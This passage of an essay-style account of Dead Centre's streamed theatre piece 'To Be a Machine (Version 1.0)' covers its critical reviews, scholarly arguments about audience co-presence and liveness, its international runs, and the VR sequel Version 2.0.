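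The hospital tablets explain very well why an actor embracing a screen could upset people that autumn, but they explain less about transhumanists. The families wanted to be in the room, holding a hand, and used the screen because they had no choice. Cannon's lines in the show are about confinement, and he mentions no one he has lost. So Walsh's account seems to fit the audience better than the people Mark describes, with Gilgamesh somewhere in between. A transhumanist could also accept the account, since grief is a common reason for wanting to cure a disease and doesn't affect whether the cure will work.

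O'Connell's position is harder to pin down than Cannon's or Walsh's. Mockingbird's *The New Gnosticism of the Transhumanists* (2017) compares him to an agnostic among believers, both repelled and drawn in. That seems right, because he shares the transhumanists' dismay at how fragile bodies are but can't see the appeal of the future they want. In the show, Mark keeps some of this sympathy. In Walsh's account of the scene with Cannon, Mark answers him with Yeats, who called the body a "dying animal" and was no happier about it than Cannon is.

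Moukarzel and Kidd are cooler towards the transhumanists' quest, which, according to The Theatre Times, they politely dismiss as a dystopian fantasy of Silicon Valley billionaires, "all tech and no sex". They are more respectful of the wish behind it. Moukarzel speaks of "an age-old yearning to transcend the body", and Kidd places the transhumanists in a long line of quest stories about where to find the essence of being human. Dead Centre writes on its page for the show that it uses the theatre to "hold a wake". Walsh's reading might lead one to expect a wake, but this one is for the idea of gathering together in a room. The loss of such gatherings seems to have troubled the directors much more than Kurzweil's views on computers did.

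## What reviewers and scholars made of it, and the sequel

### The first reviews

Most critics liked Version 1.0. Dead Centre's page for the show quotes three four-star reviews. The Sunday Times expected "the deadening gloom of a winter of virtual productions" but found this one exciting, and thought it proved that online theatre could work "masterfully". The Stage said it would make people mourn live theatre while getting excited about digital technology. The Sunday Business Post thought it did, "improbably, offer some sense of communion". Dead Centre chose these quotes and, like most theatre companies, probably left out any reservations. The star ratings are better evidence than the quotes, though the company probably wouldn't have included a two-star review either.

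Two reviews appeared on 2 October, the day after the premiere. In The Arts Review, O'Rourke wrote that Gleeson was engaging and delivered the script like a TED talk, and he found the whole production "extremely thought provoking". The staging disappointed him, because he thought the set, lighting, sound and video were workable but not memorable, even allowing for the circumstances. Musings in Intermissions gave the show four stars and called Phelan's video displays "miraculous".

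They were probably judging the same pictures by different standards. O'Rourke was comparing the show with what he had come to expect from Dead Centre, which had made a page float in *Beckett's Room* and, as The Theatre Times recalls, taken a wrecking ball to the period décor in *Chekhov's First Play*. A man among tablets on stands looks modest by comparison. The critic at Musings in Intermissions was comparing it with other plays on screens, and called it the first major streamed one. No More Workhorse adds that the audience rarely went more than a minute without a visual gag or some trickery. The design's best ideas seem to have been in the camera work, so someone looking for a striking stage picture could easily have been disappointed.

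The complaints about the writing are more serious. The critic at Musings in Intermissions found Mark's motives thin and thought some lines sounded more confident than they deserved, answering the one about dying together in a theatre with "Come again?" The critic also thought the show never fully worked out the struggle for dominance between Mark and the actor playing him. This was a missed chance, because if Gleeson is Mark's upgrade, he is also his replacement, and a contest between them could have supplied the plot that O'Connell's book lacks. In the scenes that reviewers and scholars describe, Mark chooses Gleeson, they exchange emails about a bladder and their faces merge, but neither man seems to lose anything.

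In the Trinity News review, *Tuning in rather than turning up*, Dunne was happier with this part of the show. Dunne saw the merging of actor and author as the show's major concern, and thought style and substance fitted together seamlessly. Dunne also noticed that the stage version moves away from the book towards its own unusual format. That format may explain why the thin story bothered so few people, since seeing one's own face in a closed theatre was enough of an event for an evening in October 2020.

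O'Rourke's last objection was that this attempt at theatre without bodies only reminded him how much theatre needs them. He suspected that O'Connell and the company already knew this, and he was surely right, since they had described the show as a wake for the practice of gathering in a room.

### Did the audience feel together?

Scholars have paid more attention to the "communion" that the Sunday Business Post's critic was surprised to find. They call it co-presence, which means performers and audience being together, whether in the same place or only at the same time.

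Radak argues that Version 1.0 created a "postdigital" kind of co-presence. The term describes a culture so used to digital technology that the line between digital and non-digital has become hard to draw and not very useful. The theatre scholar Matthew Causey applied the idea to performance in 2016, and Radak extends it to the relationship between performer and audience.

The first of the argument's three parts is that viewers were in two places, at home in person and in the auditorium as faces a few feet from the actor. The electronic programme included a joke about this: "Thank you for not coming." Viewers were also in two times, because each had recorded a reaction to something that had not happened yet, and the company played the recording as if it were live. The second part is that the performer and viewers were present at the same time and could interact through the chat.

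The third is emotional. Mark says what viewers may be thinking, that this isn't an ideal way to meet and that they probably miss crowded rooms, and he talks about "we" and "us". Radak calls the effect "alignment", a term from research on social media, and thinks it matters more online because closing a browser tab is much easier than walking out of a theatre. Radak quotes Ruth McGowan, the director of the Dublin Fringe Festival, who said in 2020 that she wanted online shows that people couldn't watch while hoovering. In Radak's account, even the glitches help. Bertolt Brecht exposed the machinery of theatre to make spectators step back and think, but here seeing the machinery reminded them that the actor was stuck in the same situation as they were.

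Yang starts from the same tablets but concludes, more gloomily, that viewers mostly experience absence. Yang treats the uploaded clip as a prosthesis, an artificial extension of the viewer's body that takes its place in the theatre but can't respond or grow older. Mark has just described theatre as a place where people die together in real time, but the clips seemed to Yang "already dead, or never to die".

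Yang doesn't consider this a failure. The performance theorist Philip Auslander argues that liveness depends on how an audience experiences something, so a website that responds in real time can feel live. Following him, Yang treats liveness as a feeling that changes with the technology people are used to, and doubts that it makes sense to ask whether a particular instance of it is real. Ordinary theatre also programmes its spectators, since a playwright writes a joke to get a laugh at a particular moment. When Mark finally admits that neither he nor the audience is there, Yang finds that this brings them closer than all his announcements of the time, so perhaps being absent together can also feel live.

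Walsh, whose main interest is grief, disagrees with part of the postdigital argument. He accepts that the virtual and the real are entangled, but thinks the pandemic made people feel the opposition between them more sharply. They were newly aware of bodies that could fall ill or infect somebody, while they depended on screens for nearly everything else. Walsh seems right, since people in the chat most missed the interval drinks, a distinctly physical part of theatregoing.

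Dunne-Howrie goes further than Radak in the other direction and describes the audience as "bio-techno hybrids", both flesh and data. He rightly points out that their clips were already on servers before the show began, but he also says that internet theatre has no concrete distinction between people and bots in the chat, because everything there becomes data. That would make Mark's question about whether anyone is there pointless. The distinction matters to his question because a bot can say that it misses interval drinks without missing anything.

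The chat is a good test of these theories because the company had scripted the replies that Mark read out. It most weakens the second part of Radak's argument, because although viewers shared an hour with Gleeson, apparently nothing they typed could affect him. They could affect only one another, until the chat closed. Radak says that closing it made viewers feel more isolated but also strengthened their tie to Mark, because they relied on him more. If opening and closing the chat both bring viewers closer to Mark, it's hard to imagine what would have distanced them from him.

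Dead Centre already knew how to let a spectator change a show. The company had based the whole content of its earlier Freud production at Vienna's Burgtheater on an audience member's dream, according to the theatre's page for its own version of the play, *Die Maschine in mir (Version 1.0)*. In Version 1.0, the company asked for people's faces but not their ideas. The emotional part of Radak's argument still holds, because people can feel understood by a scripted speech, an effect plays have always relied on.

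Yang's theory accounts better for the scripted chat, since it predicts that the contact will be partly false. But it may do so too easily, because if liveness is only a feeling, a scripted reply that seems spontaneous is as live as a spontaneous one. Someone who talks to an answering machine for a minute before noticing may have felt that she was having a conversation, but she wouldn't say afterwards that she'd had one. Yang shows that a performance can feel live without being live. Whether it is live can still matter, and the show relies on this when it keeps telling its audience the date and time.

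None of these arguments is based on audience research. Radak and Yang each watched one livestream, and Yang later studied the company's recording of another performance. Both often write about what "the audience" felt, though their only direct evidence is their own response as theatre scholars watching at home. Walsh recognised colleagues and students among the faces on the tablets, so quite a few specialists may have been watching, but people who came to see the actor who played Joffrey could have responded differently.

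Dunne thought the company had solved the loss of communal experience, "or at least worked around" it, though Dunne had the advantage of a friend in the same room. The reviewer at Musings in Intermissions ends by wondering whether viewers had been an audience, and answers, "We kind of were." In its summary for a later grant, published by Research Ireland, the company said it was overwhelmed by the connection made with audiences, but it was asking for money for a sequel and had reason to describe the response favourably. The critics' more modest verdicts are probably closer to what most viewers felt.

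### Vienna, Belgium, Paris and Hong Kong

The show went next to Vienna, where the Burgtheater streamed *Die Maschine in mir* ("The Machine in Me") live from its Kasino stage on New Year's Eve 2020, in Henning Bochert's German translation and with Michael Maertens as Mark. Covid had forced the theatre to postpone another production, *Tristesses*, which it said in a press release made room for a new digital project at short notice. Until then it had not streamed any of its current productions.

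Radak's description of this version as an exact replica can't be true of the speeches about Gleeson's fame, since Maertens wasn't in *Game of Thrones*. But Dead Centre's page for the production, *Die Maschine in Mir*, repeats the credits for O'Connell "as himself" and for "The Arm", which suggests that the company reused some of its recordings.

The Viennese reviews were good. The headline of Thomas Trenkler's review in the newspaper Kurier, which Walsh cites, calls the show a successful experiment. The company quotes extracts from Die Presse, which found the show "amazing and highly original", and from Kurier, whose critic says that being unable to applaud hurt most.

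After the Dublin premiere, a programme in Belgium also included the show, but because of Covid restrictions the company streamed that run from Belfast. The show also won the first Special Prize for Performance Practice from the Irish Society for Theatre Research. Scholars have written a lot about it. By 2024 Yang could list studies by Walsh, Fuchs and Radak, and a discussion by Ciara Murphy in a book on Irish performance and social change.

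In December 2021 the company took the show to Némo, a digital arts biennial in Paris, where it failed to draw people away from the concerts, plays and nightlife that had come back. Before the show's last run, at the Hong Kong Arts Festival in March 2022, Moukarzel told the Hong Kong magazine Zolima CityMag that "its meaning is getting to its sell-by date". He said the premise was that people couldn't do those other things, and so, "unluckily, it will work in Hong Kong", where restrictions were still in force.

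One poor run in Paris doesn't prove much, since a show can sell badly for many reasons, but Moukarzel had every incentive to be more cheerful in an article that the Hong Kong festival was paying for. The script also supports him. Once viewers could buy a seat in a real theatre, Mark's line about the lockdown rules keeping them away would no longer be true, and the company would have to justify the rows of tablets as a choice. Yang goes further and thinks a new audience would no longer find the show "live" enough.

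Some of its appeal could have outlasted the restrictions. Walsh attended a Dublin theatre from his kitchen in London, and remote viewing would still have suited people who live far from a theatre or can't easily leave home. But Version 1.0 treats watching from home as a loss, so it would have needed a different script to appeal to anyone who preferred it. Moukarzel and Kidd maintained that the wish to escape the body was timeless, and it did outlast the lockdowns, but the show's way of staging it did not. In 2023, the Irish Examiner's *Dublin Theatre Festival review* looked back on Version 1.0 as "the perfect Covid-era show", high praise that also ties the show to that period.

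### Version 2.0

The company first planned the sequel as a phone or tablet app, and Research Ireland lists a €49,200 grant awarded for it in 2021. Users would choose the set, music and design, upload themselves and become the performer in their own play, wherever they were. The company expected an audience of 1,760 and a premiere in October 2022.

The sequel opened on 28 September 2023 at Smock Alley Theatre in Dublin, where audiences had to attend in person and wear virtual-reality headsets. In its publicity, Dead Centre joked that virtual reality would soon feel more immersive than reality itself, which "might mean we never have to go to the theatre again".

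The Irish Times' *To Be a Machine (Version 2.0) review* (2023) describes spectators sitting in a small circle, each with a headset and earphones that cut them off from the others. The reviewer wondered whether everyone was watching the same thing. At one point somebody the reviewer couldn't see gently touched their shoulder, which the reviewer assumed was part of the show. Physical contact with the audience wasn't possible in Version 1.0, where Gleeson could only put his arms round a tablet.

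Inside the headset, Gleeson stands in front of a stage curtain and promises a performance that will make everyone fully present. Spectators then see his day through his eyes, with his voice in their heads. He slips out mid-performance and walks the streets of Temple Bar, Dublin's nightlife district, where people he doesn't recognise call out to him. When he mumbles that he doesn't feel himself, they answer, "Who among us?" He asks for painkillers for a headache and is told to come back when he is not in pain.

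Then he meets his double, an actor played by Jack Gleeson, and the comedy turns to distress. He runs into his former girlfriend, played by Caoimhe Coburn Gray, who left him because he was no longer present in their relationship. The Irish Times thought the production became more than a clever exercise about acting at this point. The sequel also addresses the complaint that Version 1.0 never developed the struggle between the actor and the man he plays, though Gleeson is now on both sides of that struggle. The review doesn't mention freezers, biohackers or Mark. Transhumanism is reduced to the question of whether a machine could let one person merge with another's consciousness.

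That question remains open even with the headset. A spectator who sees what Gleeson sees and hears his voice still feels her own sensations, such as a headache, and not his. She gets his visual point of view, which a film camera could already supply, though not in every direction at once. The company seems aware of this gap, since the man whose view she shares can't connect with anything either.

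Most of Version 2.0 was a recording, filmed with a 360-degree camera and a supporting cast of eight. A short section was live, and The Irish Times found it the most artificial part, "theatrical even", but suspected that this was intentional. This reaction suggests that bringing the audience back into the room did not settle the arguments about liveness. It fits Yang's view that people's sense of what is live depends on what they are used to, since an actor in the room may seem unfamiliar after most of an hour in a headset.

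The other reviews that the company quotes are also favourable, and it lists four-star ratings from The Stage, The Irish Times and the Irish Examiner. The Stage compared the show's worlds within worlds to the film *Inception*. The Irish Examiner found it unsettling to see "our own face appearing before us" in the streets of Temple Bar, and described the show as a reminder that human contact is what makes theatre. O'Rourke had drawn much the same lesson from Version 1.0, at a time when such contact was illegal.

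Version 2.0 has been staged over a longer period than the original, whose runs spanned less than 18 months. It went to the Comédie de Reims in France in February 2025 and to Theater Heilbronn in Germany that November. From 21 to 25 July 2026 it played at Project Arts Centre, where the tablets had stood in 2020. The venue listed 15 one-hour performances over the five days, at €20 to €24, with a warning about representations of suicide, and still advertised the show with the reviews from 2023. Ticket holders again had to submit an image of their face, this time a photo, and also had to attend in person.
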